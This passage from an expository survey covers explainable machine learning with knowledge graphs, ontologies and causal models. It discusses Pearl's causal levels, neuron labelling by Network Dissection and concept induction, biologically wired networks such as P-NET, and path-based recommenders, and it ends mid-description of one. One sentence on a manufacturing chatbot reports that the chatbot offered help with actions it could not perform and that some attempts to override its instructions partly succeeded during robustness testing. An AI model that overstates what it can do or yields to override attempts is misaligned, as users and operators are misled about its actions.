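# Explaining Machine-Learning Predictions with Knowledge Graphs and Causal Models

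## Opaque models, knowledge graphs and causal models

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to help people understand why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Many of its methods work on the model alone, either by measuring which parts of the input affected the output or by fitting a simpler model that behaves similarly. Other methods add human knowledge from outside the model in a form people can inspect, usually a knowledge graph, which records facts about named things, or a causal model, which records what affects what. Researchers call a system that combines such a structure with a learned model a hybrid.

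A medical case shows why someone might want an explanation for a prediction. In the mid-1990s, a project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they had a 0.86 chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor for risk, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the patient's findings. For each patient, the network output one probability of death, say 0.05. A doctor cannot tell from that number which findings produced it, by what steps, or whether those steps make medical sense. Such a model is opaque, meaning that a person cannot tell from its inner steps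 alone why it gave an output.

The project also tried a less accurate program that learned readable rules, and one of the rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthmatic patients. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. As Caruana and colleagues point out, the team could have corrected that one error in the networks, but could not know what else might need correcting. It therefore chose logistic regression, where anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

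### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, each of the form subject, relation, object. Schramm, Wehner and Schmid (2024), in *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs*, use the example "Klara, worksAt, BMW"; the usual name for such a fact is a triple. Three linked facts from medicine might be:

- (asthma, is a, chronic respiratory disease)
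- (chronic respiratory disease, affects, lungs)
- (pneumonia, affects, lungs)

Because the triples share entities, a program can follow a path from asthma through the lungs to pneumonia, and a person can check each step.

An ontology defines the classes and relations that a knowledge graph may use and the rules for combining them. An ontology for this graph could require "affects" to link a disease to a body part, in that order, and could state that whatever applies to a class of diseases applies to each disease in it. A reasoning program could then derive (asthma, affects, lungs), even if nobody had entered it, and reject (lungs, affects, asthma) as malformed.

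A triple is made of names, but neural networks compute with numbers, so the names are converted into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a thing or word and is learned from data. One family of methods treats a relation as a shift from one embedding to another. If asthma has the embedding (0.2, 0.9) and "affects" has (0.5, −0.3), then the embedding of lungs should lie near their sum, (0.7, 0.6). Training adjusts all the lists until true triples fit this pattern and invented ones do not. A triple that is missing from the graph but fits well is then a candidate for a new fact. Real embeddings are far longer than two numbers, and Schramm and colleagues note that at scale people can no longer make sense of them. The conversion therefore loses the readability that made the graph attractive.

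A graph neural network computes each node's embedding from those of its neighbours. In one round, a node v with current embedding h(v) gets a new one,

h′(v) = σ( A·h(v) + B·Σ h(u) ),

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v, A and B are tables of learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. After one round the embedding of asthma carries some information about chronic respiratory disease; after three rounds, if messages may pass along links in both directions, it carries some about pneumonia as well. A final layer turns the embeddings into a prediction. Such a network plainly uses the graph, but nobody can read off from its output which of the facts mattered.

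### Causal models and three kinds of question

The three triples connect asthma with pneumonia, but they contain no information about what would happen to an asthmatic patient whom the hospital sent home. Predicting that requires a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it directly affects, and usually more information than the graph contains. *Position* (Karimi, 2026), which argues that all explanation of AI is fundamentally causal, adopts a definition of a structural causal model with four parts: the variables of interest, the unobserved influences on them, an equation that determines each variable from its direct causes and its unobserved influences, and a probability distribution over those influences.

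A toy version of the pneumonia case, with invented numbers, has arrows from asthma to intensive care, from asthma to death, and from intensive care to death. The severity of the infection, u, goes unrecorded and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Asthma and intensive care each count as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and two equations do the work:

- intensive care = asthma (every asthmatic gets it and nobody else does)
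- the patient dies if u + 20 × asthma − 25 × intensive care is more than 90

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing means inferring one thing from observing another, such as a disease from a symptom. In the toy hospital, 10% of patients without asthma die (those with u above 90), compared with only 5% of patients with asthma (those with u above 95). A model that learns from the records that asthma is associated with lower risk has therefore learned a correct association.

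Doing concerns the effect of an action. Pearl's example is whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Here the intervention is that the hospital stops giving asthmatics intensive care. To model this, we replace the equation for intensive care with 0 and leave the other equations unchanged. An asthmatic then dies whenever u is above 70, which happens in 30% of cases. The triage decision depended on this number, which can't be inferred from the 5% in the records.

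Imagining means working out what would have happened in the same case had some variable been different, such as whether an asthmatic who went to intensive care and lived would have died without it. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) sets out Pearl's procedure for doing this, in three steps he named abduction, action and prediction.

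1. Infer the unobserved influences from what happened. She survived with care, so her u was at most 95.
2. Change the variable. Set intensive care to 0.
3. Recompute. Without care she dies if u is above 70, and 25 of the 95 points still open to her lie there, so the answer is about 26%.

The figure for her is lower than the 30% for asthmatics in general because her survival has ruled out the worst infections.

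Pearl's main claim is that information from a lower level cannot settle a question on a higher one. In the toy hospital, every asthmatic received intensive care, so the 30% could not be derived from the records, however many there were. It came from the equation, and therefore from whoever wrote it. Even a controlled experiment can only be used to answer questions up to the level of doing, since nobody can give a patient the drug and then observe how the same patient would have fared without it.

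Sometimes a causal graph lets ordinary records answer a question about doing. Suppose that Z is the only variable that affects both a treatment X and an outcome Y. Then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values z of Z.

The formula calculates how often the outcome follows the treatment within each group, then averages these rates in proportion to group size. It depends on the assumption that there is no other common cause, and Pearl adds that in this case the data can neither support nor refute the graph.

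He placed nearly all the machine learning of 2018 on the level of seeing, regardless of network size. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still places supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples, on that level, and places programs that learn by trying out actions one level higher.

### What an explanation is about

For the pneumonia network, "The predicted risk is low partly because this patient has asthma" explains the model and may well be correct. "Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous" is also correct, but it explains the disease and links asthma to higher risk, not lower. A hybrid combines the model's score with facts about lungs from a knowledge graph or causal model, so its designers can inadvertently present an explanation of the disease as an explanation of the model.

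The term "counterfactual explanation" adds to this problem. Carloni and colleagues warn that in most of the explainable-AI literature, it means the smallest change to the input that would alter the model's output. "Had the record shown asthma, the prediction would have been low risk" can be a good explanation in this sense, but producing it requires no causal model, and we can't infer from it how asthma affects a patient.

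An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the model's output. It is plausible if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. A doctor who is told that a patient scored low because she is young and breathing normally may well accept the explanation, even if her asthma contributed most to the low score. Knowledge graphs make this problem worse because any path through a good graph consists of sensible facts, so it sounds right whether or not the model used it.

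A post-hoc explanation is produced for a model that has already been trained. Because the method works from outside the model, Schramm and colleagues write, nothing guarantees that its explanations are faithful. A built-in explanation is read from steps that the model must go through to reach its output. *Graph Learning* (2025) describes networks of this type in which one module selects a small piece of the input graph and a second module makes the prediction from that piece. The piece is the explanation, and the prediction does depend on it. However, it doesn't explain why the first module selected that piece, because that module is itself a learned network.

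### From printed rules to hybrids

Early expert systems, which reasoned with rules taken from human specialists, hardly had this problem. The best known was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections. One of its rules was that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty, that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, explains that the designers built all the rules from 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so that the program could translate any rule into a sentence. MYCIN also recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried.

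Explaining a conclusion then largely meant printing the rules. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule the program was trying to apply, including which conditions were already met and which one was still open. Typing WHY again displayed the higher-level rule that would use the first rule's conclusion. Typing HOW for any condition showed its source, which might be another rule or the doctor's own earlier reply.

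These traces were faithful, but doctors could still find them unhelpful. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe observed that many rules left out the mechanism behind them. For example, MYCIN could recommend two antibiotics together without any mention that each strengthens the other. Their own prototype, from the early 1980s, stored chains of causes and rated each link for difficulty. When a user of modest expertise asked how an overactive parathyroid gland leads to kidney stones, the prototype gave two steps, by way of excess calcium in the blood, and it gave four if the user asked for more detail.

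Rules were slow to write by hand, and large rule bases were hard to maintain. Models that learn from data replaced them, but these models did not produce a printable trace. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) surveyed this history in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* and found two uses for knowledge in the hybrid systems that followed. It can give people an intuition of how an opaque model works, for instance by matching parts of an image network with concepts, which are nameable properties such as "striped". It can also provide a vocabulary for explaining the model's conclusions. *Knowledge Graphs and Explainable AI as Complementary Resources for Urban Mining* (2026) is a current example of the second use. Its method takes attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed, and restates them in a graph's controlled terms, adding up the scores of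 parts to get a score for the whole.

Neither use covers everything a person may want to know. *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020), a companion chapter, lists nine types of explanation, each with a question that a clinician might ask. Answering "What steps were taken by the system?" requires a trace like MYCIN's. A knowledge graph may hold the answer to "What is the biological basis for this recommendation?" But "What would happen if this recommendation is followed?" is a question about the effect of an action.

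The knowledge can enter at three stages. In *Knowledge-graph-based explainable AI*, Rajabi and Etminani (2022) reviewed 40 studies from 2018 to 2021 and sorted them by stage. Healthcare was the subject of 43% of the studies.

| Where the graph enters | Studies | What it does there |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 24 | Shapes the data, for example by supplying readable features of drugs |
| In the model | 9 | Takes part in training, for example by passing information between the labels of an image classifier |
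| After the model | 8 | Supplies reasons or evidence for outputs, with the model left as it was |

The figures add up to 41 because one study used a graph both before and in the model. They show what researchers tried, and a study could be included without evidence that its explanations were faithful or useful. A graph that only supplies features can leave the model as opaque as before. The review also left out recommender systems, and its studies predate the large language models that now make it easy to add an explanation after a prediction is made. *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026) describes a program for manufacturing that searches a knowledge graph for facts related to a model's output, then uses a language model to turn them into plain prose. The original model doesn't change, and the text can describe the factory accurately but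 omit whatever influenced the prediction.

Researchers disagree about which of these combinations is worth building. Some hold that an opaque model mainly lacks a human vocabulary, which a graph or a set of concepts can provide. Others prefer to compute the prediction through the knowledge graph itself, and many recent systems do this with language models. A third group thinks that no explanation is adequate without a causal model of the world, while sceptics reply that the added structure is unnecessary or even misleading. The evidence bears on four disputed questions: whether the knowledge improves predictions compared with a randomised control (the same system trained or run with its knowledge shuffled), whether the explanations accurately describe the model, whether the graphs are trustworthy, and whether people make better decisions with the explanations than without them.

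## The view that opaque models need a human vocabulary

One group of researchers would leave the trained model unchanged and link its neurons, inputs and outputs to terms from an ontology or a knowledge graph. They think the network's calculations may be perfectly good and that people mainly lack a way to refer to its parts. A neuron has an index and an activation, the number it outputs for a given input, and neither means anything to a doctor or a factory worker. This approach differs from a concept bottleneck model, which has to predict through named concepts from the start.

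In *On The Role of Knowledge Graphs in Explainable AI*, Lecue argues for this view using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an image classifier's output. He objects that these maps carry no semantics and leave interpretation to the viewer. If a map highlights a patch of road, one viewer may see a crosswalk and another only stripes. He argues that a knowledge graph could supply the meaning. Lecue holds a qualified version of the view, since he also wants new network architectures with explanation designed in.

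Plain English also supplies words, but an ontology has rules that exclude unintended readings of its terms, according to Confalonieri and Guizzardi in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*. In their university example, "collaborates with" works in both directions but "supervised by" does not, so nobody can mistake one relation for the other. They also describe Tiddi and colleagues' template for explanations, which has slots for the event to be explained, the underlying theory, the situation in which the explanation applies and the condition it relies on.

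Chari and colleagues, including the knowledge-representation researcher Deborah McGuinness, argue that a model that outputs only a score or a probability leaves out the context people need to act on the result. They want explanations to use terms the user already knows, define the others, and record where the knowledge came from.

Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University applies the same thinking to the inside of a network. The group wants to label individual neurons without choosing the candidate labels by hand, because a person who chooses the list may find only what they expected.

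### Naming a unit by where it responds

The first systematic attempt at this used a large set of labelled pictures and no knowledge graph. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, studied image networks made of units that each scan the whole picture for one pattern. A unit's output is a coarse map of how strongly it responds in each place. The team merged several collections of pictures with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel, and then generated a colour label for every pixel from a list of eleven common colour names. This gave over a thousand concepts. The procedure for one unit is:

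1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's map.
2. Find the level that the unit exceeds in only 0.5% of all places across all pictures. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and keep the region above that level.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that lie in both the unit's region and the labelled region by the number that lie in either. Both counts run over the whole collection.
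4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, the labelled lamps cover 110, and the two share 60. Together they cover 100 + 110 − 60 = 150 pixels, so the score is 60/150 = 0.40. Real units score lower. The ten units of one network that Bau and colleagues show on the project's website, with labels such as dog, train and airplane, score from about 0.09 to 0.29. The cut-off is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels each would pass if they shared only 8. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes how many units get names but not which networks rank highest.

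To check the names, human raters looked at 15 pictures with a unit's strongest regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last of the five layers tested, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units for which raters had already agreed with a human-written description, so they leave out units that nobody could name.

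A second experiment tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. Among a thousand concepts, any random mixture might match one equally well. The team replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The later layers can undo the mixing exactly, so the network loses no accuracy. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned individual units with nameable concepts more than chance explains. The experiment also shows that a network does not need this alignment to classify accurately.

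Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit can only get a name that is on the list. A unit that responds to an unlisted concept will score badly, even if its pattern is clear to a person. The choice of a listed name can also be subjective. For one unit, the procedure chose "crosswalk", while a human annotator had written "horizontal lines".

### Concept induction

Concept induction replaces the short list with a large class hierarchy, and the overlap score with a logical search. It takes a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples and a knowledge base. A reasoning program then looks for a description that, according to the knowledge base, fits all the positives and none of the negatives. The description can combine classes, as in "contains a mountain and contains bushes". If nothing separates the two sets perfectly, the program ranks the candidates by coverage:

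coverage = (positives that fit + negatives that do not fit) / (all examples)

*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), a study from Hitzler's group, used this to label neurons in a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, highway and street. The network classified 86% of its validation photographs correctly. The knowledge base was a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. Each photograph came with a list of the objects in it, and the program linked the photograph to any class whose name exactly matched that of a listed object. The lists were never part of the network's input.

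The team examined the 64 neurons of a layer near the output, where earlier work suggested that neurons respond more to whole objects than to lines and textures. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network. For each neuron, they counted a photograph as positive if it produced at least 80% of the neuron's highest activation, and as negative if it produced at most 20%. The best description of neuron 1 was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994.

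The label was still a hypothesis, so the team tested it on images from outside the dataset. They collected 233 images by searching Google for "crosswalk" and ran 186 of them through the network. Neuron 1 activated for 165 (89%), which confirmed the label because the threshold was 80%. The team then statistically compared the neuron's responses to the remaining 47 images with its responses to images found using the other neurons' labels. It responded more strongly to the crosswalk images, with a mean activation of 4.17 against 0.67.

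Fourteen of the 64 neurons had not responded to any picture. The other 50 all received labels with a coverage of at least 0.96, but only 20 of those labels passed on the new images. Of those 20, all except "building" then passed the statistical test. Neuron 60 had the label "paper towels, jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new images for that label activated it.

Coverage can be so high for a useless label partly because the negatives outnumber the positives, and the formula counts every negative that a description excludes as a success. With 10 positives and 490 negatives, a description that fits no picture at all would score 490/500 = 0.98. A program with two million classes to choose from is also likely to find some odd pair of objects that happens to occur in the positives. The evidence for the labels therefore comes almost entirely from the new images.

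Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with two methods that use learned models to propose labels. CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to 20,000 common English words through a network trained on images and text, produced confirmed labels for 8 neurons. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, working from the object lists, produced them for 27, more than concept induction. But many of GPT-4's labels were repeats, such as "bathroom" and "street scene". Concept induction produced 19 distinct labels, GPT-4 14 and CLIP-Dissect 5, and Dalal and colleagues prefer their own method on this count. They add that CLIP and GPT-4 are themselves opaque, so using them to explain a network means trusting a second network that nobody can inspect. This is a fair point about how labels are proposed, but the test on new images works the same way for all three methods.

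The method carries over to other data. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and collection of scenes. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these passed the statistical test. The variety of labels grew less than their number, since six neurons got the label "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scenes that the network learned to recognise. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) extends the approach to networks that identify musical genres and instruments, with acoustic tags in place of objects. To confirm a label there, the neuron needs to activate for only half of the matching held-out recordings, which is a weaker standard than the one used for photographs.

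All of the image studies so far had used the names of objects. In November 2026, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) switched to words for visual properties in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*. Networks that classify crops, weeds and plant diseases can often do so from a patch of 20 by 20 pixels that shows little but background. On one dataset with two classes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, networks reached 86% to 92% from such patches, although an uneven mix of classes accounts for part of the effect across the datasets. Object names are of little use for describing a patch of soil, so the team computed 338 measurements per patch, such as contrast, coarseness and edge direction, sorted the values into ranges, and stored them in a knowledge graph for the reasoner to search.

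They used 70% of the patches to choose neurons and find descriptions, and tested the results on the other 30%. Of 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a visual feature, 27.4% passed the test. The rate averaged 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest ones, which roughly fits the idea that texture words suit the middle of a network and object words suit the end. The rate was highest (40.5%) in the sugarcane networks, which relied moderately on background, and lowest (19.2%) in the cassava networks, which relied on it heavily. The networks that relied most on background therefore did not have the most neurons with a describable response to it, so a count of successfully labelled neurons is a poor guide to how far a network depends on background.

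### How much of a unit a label covers

A label can pass all these tests and still describe only part of what a neuron responds to. In the 2024 study, concept induction labelled neuron 3 "night table", CLIP-Dissect labelled it "dresser" and GPT-4 labelled it "bedroom". For each label, at least 90% of the new images activated the neuron, and all three labels passed the statistical test. Perhaps the neuron responds to bedrooms in general, or to wooden furniture, or to something that all these pictures share and nobody has named. The tests can't distinguish between the three labels because they measure only whether the neuron responds to pictures of the named thing.

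The confirmation rule of Dalal and colleagues explicitly ignores how often a neuron activates for everything else. Several confirmed neurons activate for most things:

| Study | Label | Activated by images of the label | Activated by other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalal and colleagues (2024) | crosswalk | 89% | 29% |
| Dalal and colleagues (2024) | central reservation | 96% | 85% |
| Sen Sarma and colleagues | dishwasher | 96% | 25% |
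| Sen Sarma and colleagues | fence | 99% | 78% |

Crosswalk is one of the cleaner cases, but the label can still mislead. If one street photograph in ten shows a crosswalk and the rates in the table apply, then out of 1,000 photographs, neuron 1 activates for 89 of the 100 with a crosswalk and 261 of the 900 without. Someone who took its activation to mean that the network had detected a crosswalk would be wrong about three times in four. The team looked at the other pictures that had activated neuron 1 and suspected that different road features were responsible. They also noticed that several of the pictures contained bushes.

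*Network Dissection* faces the same difficulty. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even its best examples overlap with their concept by only about 30%, and that in the network with the most nameable units, only a small fraction pass the 4% cut-off. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. A single concept can also match many units, up to 37 for "airplane", which makes it misleading to call any one of them "the airplane unit".

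The same paper raises a separate problem, which is that a unit may respond to a concept without the network using that response for anything. It proposes removing the unit to see whether the network gets worse at recognising the concept. By the paper's standard, a network represents a concept in a unit only if the unit responds to the concept and removing the unit destroys the network's ability to use that concept. In follow-up work by the *Network Dissection* team, removing units reduced performance on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

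Hitzler's group can reasonably reply that its labels are at least testable. The label "neuron 60 responds to paper towels and jars" makes a prediction about new pictures, which a saliency map does not, and that prediction turned out to be false. Testing on new images eliminated 30 of the 50 labels in the 2024 study, all of which had looked excellent on the original photographs. Held-out tests can therefore catch wrong labels. They could also catch labels that are too narrow if the rule for confirmation limited responses to other images, and Dalal and colleagues mention the off-target rates as a possible route to better labels. But these tests cannot show whether a neuron affects the model's prediction, because they only observe the neuron and never change it.

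### Graphs attached to finished systems

Other researchers apply the vocabulary to what surrounds a model rather than to its neurons. *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, the manufacturing project, concerns a robot arm that places screws into holes at various angles. Several models, from logistic regression to a neural network, use the shape of the screw and the settings of the arm to predict whether a placement will succeed. The knowledge graph records the tasks, datasets, models and hardware, along with the output of standard explanation methods, such as scores for how much each input contributed. Anything the system reports about a model's reasons comes from those scores, so it can't be more faithful to the model than the method that produced them.

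To answer a question, the program first sends the graph's list of classes to a language model, GPT-4o, which picks the relevant ones. For "Which tasks does this dataset influence?", GPT-4o picks the class of datasets. It then selects that dataset as a starting point and requests connected nodes in rounds, until it signals that it has enough information or a round returns nothing new. The written answer uses the collected facts, which in this case show that the dataset influences only screw placement. The designers avoided having the language model write formal database queries because those would be another source of error.

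Twenty people with professional experience in AI rated the answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness, structure and length, once in the role of a developer and once in the role of a factory worker. The ratings were middling to high. They measure only presentation, since the researchers had checked the facts beforehand, and none came from actual factory workers. A separate set of 24 awkward questions was more revealing. The system usually corrected false premises, but it also offered help with actions it couldn't perform, and some attempts to override its instructions partly succeeded. When asked "What task is easier?", it answered that picking up screws was easier than placing them, and gave as one reason that the graph contained no models for picking. The graph's vocabulary was well defined, but the language model treated a gap in the records as evidence that the task was easier, which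 the graph did not support.

The CKG Clinical Explanation Engine restricts the language model's role much more. In *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, Das (2026) built the engine on an existing program that uses a clinical knowledge graph ("CKG") to score patients for diseases such as dengue and malaria. Without changing the scores, the engine turns the program's outputs into facts, applies explicit rules to them, and writes a report from the conclusions. A language model may reword the report but may not add a diagnosis, a measurement or a test, and Das left this optional step out of his evaluation. The underlying program is a reasoner that involves no training, so its outputs are easier to explain than a neural network's.

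Much of the design serves to separate cases that a careless report would call "missing". For each finding, the engine records separately whether anyone measured it, how completely the graph can represent it, and how strongly it counts towards the disease. One patient in the dengue analysis had thickened blood, which counted fully (1.000), and a mildly low platelet count, which counted almost fully (0.953). The patient's white-cell finding did not count at all, but the report must not list it as absent, because it was still observed. Nobody had run the laboratory tests for the virus itself. A finding can lead to a recommended test only if nobody has measured it and a fixed policy lists that test for the disease.

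In the October 2026 version of the evaluation, Das checked 20,160 traces, three diseases for each of 6,720 patients, and found all of them complete, meaning that each step lists its premises, the rule applied, the conclusion and a reason or source. He also compared how different parts of the exported data described the same measurement. They agreed in 99.7% of about a million rows, and all 3,036 disagreements fell into three patterns. In each, one table marked a measurement as observed while another marked it as "missing", a label that meant the graph had no representation for it. The two tables used similar words for different things, a confusion that a shared vocabulary should prevent.

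Das says these results show that the recommendations can be audited, not that they are clinically correct. A reader can trace any recommendation back to a rule and from there to the patient's data, much as a doctor could with MYCIN. He leaves it to clinicians and future trials to determine whether the rules reflect good medicine and whether the reports improve anyone's decisions. A wrong platelet threshold would pass all his checks, though the trace would show a doctor which rule to dispute.

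## The view that predictions should be computed through a knowledge graph

Some researchers want a model to compute every prediction through the named things and relations in a knowledge graph, because adding a label or report to a finished model leaves its calculation unchanged. For example, a program might be built so that it can conclude that a drug may treat a disease only by following a path from the drug to a protein it binds, and from that protein to the disease. The path is then the explanation, and nobody has to reconstruct afterwards how the program reached its conclusion.

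Xian, Fu and colleagues (2019) make this case for online shops in *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation*. An earlier recommender compared the embeddings of customers and products, picked the products that matched best, and then searched a knowledge graph for a path between customer and product. A customer might be told, correctly, that a shampoo came from a brand she had bought before, even if the brand had played no part in the recommendation. Xian and colleagues object that such paths are "detached from the actual decision-making process". In medicine, computing predictions through a graph appeals most to people who work on drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a review from September 2026, describes biomedical graphs as valuable because a model can use them both to infer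 that a drug suits a disease and to supply a path that a pharmacologist can interpret.

Three designs follow from this view, and they differ in how much of the explanation is built into the prediction process. Programs that predict by rules or paths build in the most. A rule learner's explanation is fully built in, since the rule it displays produced the score, while a path-finding agent's is only partly built in. Networks wired by an ontology have a readable structure from the start, but finding out which parts of the structure mattered for a prediction requires a post-hoc calculation. A graph neural network with an explainer gives a post-hoc explanation.

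### Networks wired by an ontology

In an ordinary neural network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and no unit stands for anything in particular. DCell, which Ma and colleagues published in 2018, replaced this arrangement with the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do in cells that runs from narrow processes to broad ones. *The Rise of Hypothesis-Driven Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* describes DCell as simulating the growth of yeast cells, which depends on interactions among many genes. Its designers called it a visible neural network because each part corresponds to a known part of the cell.

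In *CellGO*, a 2023 relative of DCell that predicts cell types, the units for a process receive input from the units of its direct subprocesses and from any genes that belong to the process but to none of its subprocesses. The units for DNA repair, for example, would take input from the units for particular kinds of repair. Each process gets 20 to 50 units because it may do several things, so even a named process is represented by a list of numbers rather than a single readable value. To measure how much a gene matters to a process, CellGO sets the gene's activity to 0 and recomputes the prediction. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, but on the model rather than on a cell.

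Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, applied the idea to patients. Their network, P-NET, distinguishes primary prostate cancers from metastatic ones that have become resistant to hormone treatment. The wiring comes from Reactome, a database of biological pathways. The input records mutations, extra copies and lost copies of each gene, and these three values feed one unit for that gene. Gene units feed units for narrow pathways, which feed units for broader ones, through five layers of pathways. Each layer computes

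y = f( (M ∗ W)ᵀ x + b ),

where x is the output of the layer below, W holds the learned weights, b is a learned offset and f squeezes the result into a fixed range. M is a mask with a 1 wherever Reactome records a link and a 0 everywhere else, and ∗ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. If a gene has a weight of 0.8 to a pathway it belongs to and 0.5 to one it doesn't, the mask leaves 0.8 and 0. Training can adjust the first weight but can't bring back the second. P-NET has about 71,000 weights, while a fully connected network with the same units would have more than 270 million.

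The team used 1,013 cancers, of which 333 were resistant, and kept a tenth for testing. P-NET had a 0.93 chance of ranking a randomly chosen resistant cancer above a randomly chosen primary one, which was better than logistic regression, decision trees and other standard methods. In two outside groups of patients, it correctly classified 73% of primary and 80% of metastatic tumours. The primary patients it wrongly placed in the resistant class were more likely to show signs that their cancer had returned, so some of them may have had more dangerous tumours. P-NET also did better on average than a fully connected network with the same number of weights, and the difference was statistically significant for training sets of up to 500 patients. That result favours sparse connections, but showing that the biology in those connections helps would require a comparison with randomly rewired pathways.

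Elmarakeby and colleagues used an existing method, DeepLIFT, to find out which units mattered. DeepLIFT compares the network's output for a patient with its output for a reference input, and divides the difference among the units of a layer so that the shares add up to it. If the output rises from 0.3 to 0.9, three genes might get shares of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05. The team added up each unit's shares over all test patients and dropped the sign of the total. Shares of +0.3 in one patient and −0.3 in another therefore cancel out, although the gene mattered in both. The team also divided the scores of units with exceptionally many links by the number of links, because heavily studied genes appear in many pathways and could rank high for that reason alone.

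These scores are post-hoc, since DeepLIFT works on a trained network and other methods would assign credit differently. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* describes Fortelny and Bock's knowledge-primed networks as a similar mixture of explanation from the design and explanation after training. P-NET's designers also attached a small predictor to every hidden layer, to make each layer useful by itself, and averaged the results. One of those predictors takes the gene units directly as input, so part of the final prediction doesn't pass through any pathway.

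The highest-ranking genes included *AR*, *PTEN*, *RB1* and *TP53*, which cancer researchers already knew to drive the disease. *MDM4* was less expected, and the team followed it up:

- Resistant cancers had many extra copies of *MDM4* more often than primary ones did.
- In an earlier experiment that made prostate cancer cells overproduce thousands of genes, extra *MDM4* was associated with resistance to enzalutamide, a drug for resistant cancer.
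- When the team disabled *MDM4* in four lines of prostate cancer cells, viability after 12 days was about 50% to 80% lower than in control cells.
- A compound that blocks the MDM4 protein, and also its relative MDM2, worked better on cells with a normal *TP53* gene. This fits the known biology, since MDM4 acts by suppressing p53, the protein that *TP53* encodes.

The last two experiments are interventions, and they are good evidence that prostate cancer cells depend on *MDM4*. They don't test whether DeepLIFT measured the gene's role in the network correctly, because the cells would have responded the same way if it hadn't. A simple count of gene copies also separates the two groups of patients. P-NET provided a reason to look at this gene among thousands, which is useful in research even if the importance scores are only roughly faithful.

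P-NET's designers acknowledge that it depends on the quality of the pathway annotations that fix its wiring. The network cannot learn a link that is missing from Reactome, however much data it is trained on. *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* (April 2026) reproduced the original results with new software and found P-NET's importance scores more stable than those of other deep models, though instability between training runs remains a weakness of such scores.

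### Paths that an agent finds

A network wired according to an ontology has the same structure for every case. Xian and colleagues instead trained a program to find a separate path for each recommendation. Their method, PGPR, uses a graph of customers, products, brands, categories and words from reviews. A path might run from a customer to a shampoo she bought, then to its brand, then to a conditioner of the same brand. The program, called an agent, learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries steps and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to high rewards.

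1. *State.* The agent's input consists of the embeddings of the customer, the node it has reached, the node before that and the relation between the two.
2. *Action.* It follows one link to a node it hasn't visited. Because some nodes have thousands of links, a scoring function first cuts the choice to the 250 that look most relevant to the customer.
3. *Reward.* The agent gets nothing until the end of the path, and nothing then if it hasn't reached a product. Otherwise it gets the product's score for this customer divided by the best score any product has for her. A score of 6 against a best of 8 gives a reward of 0.75.
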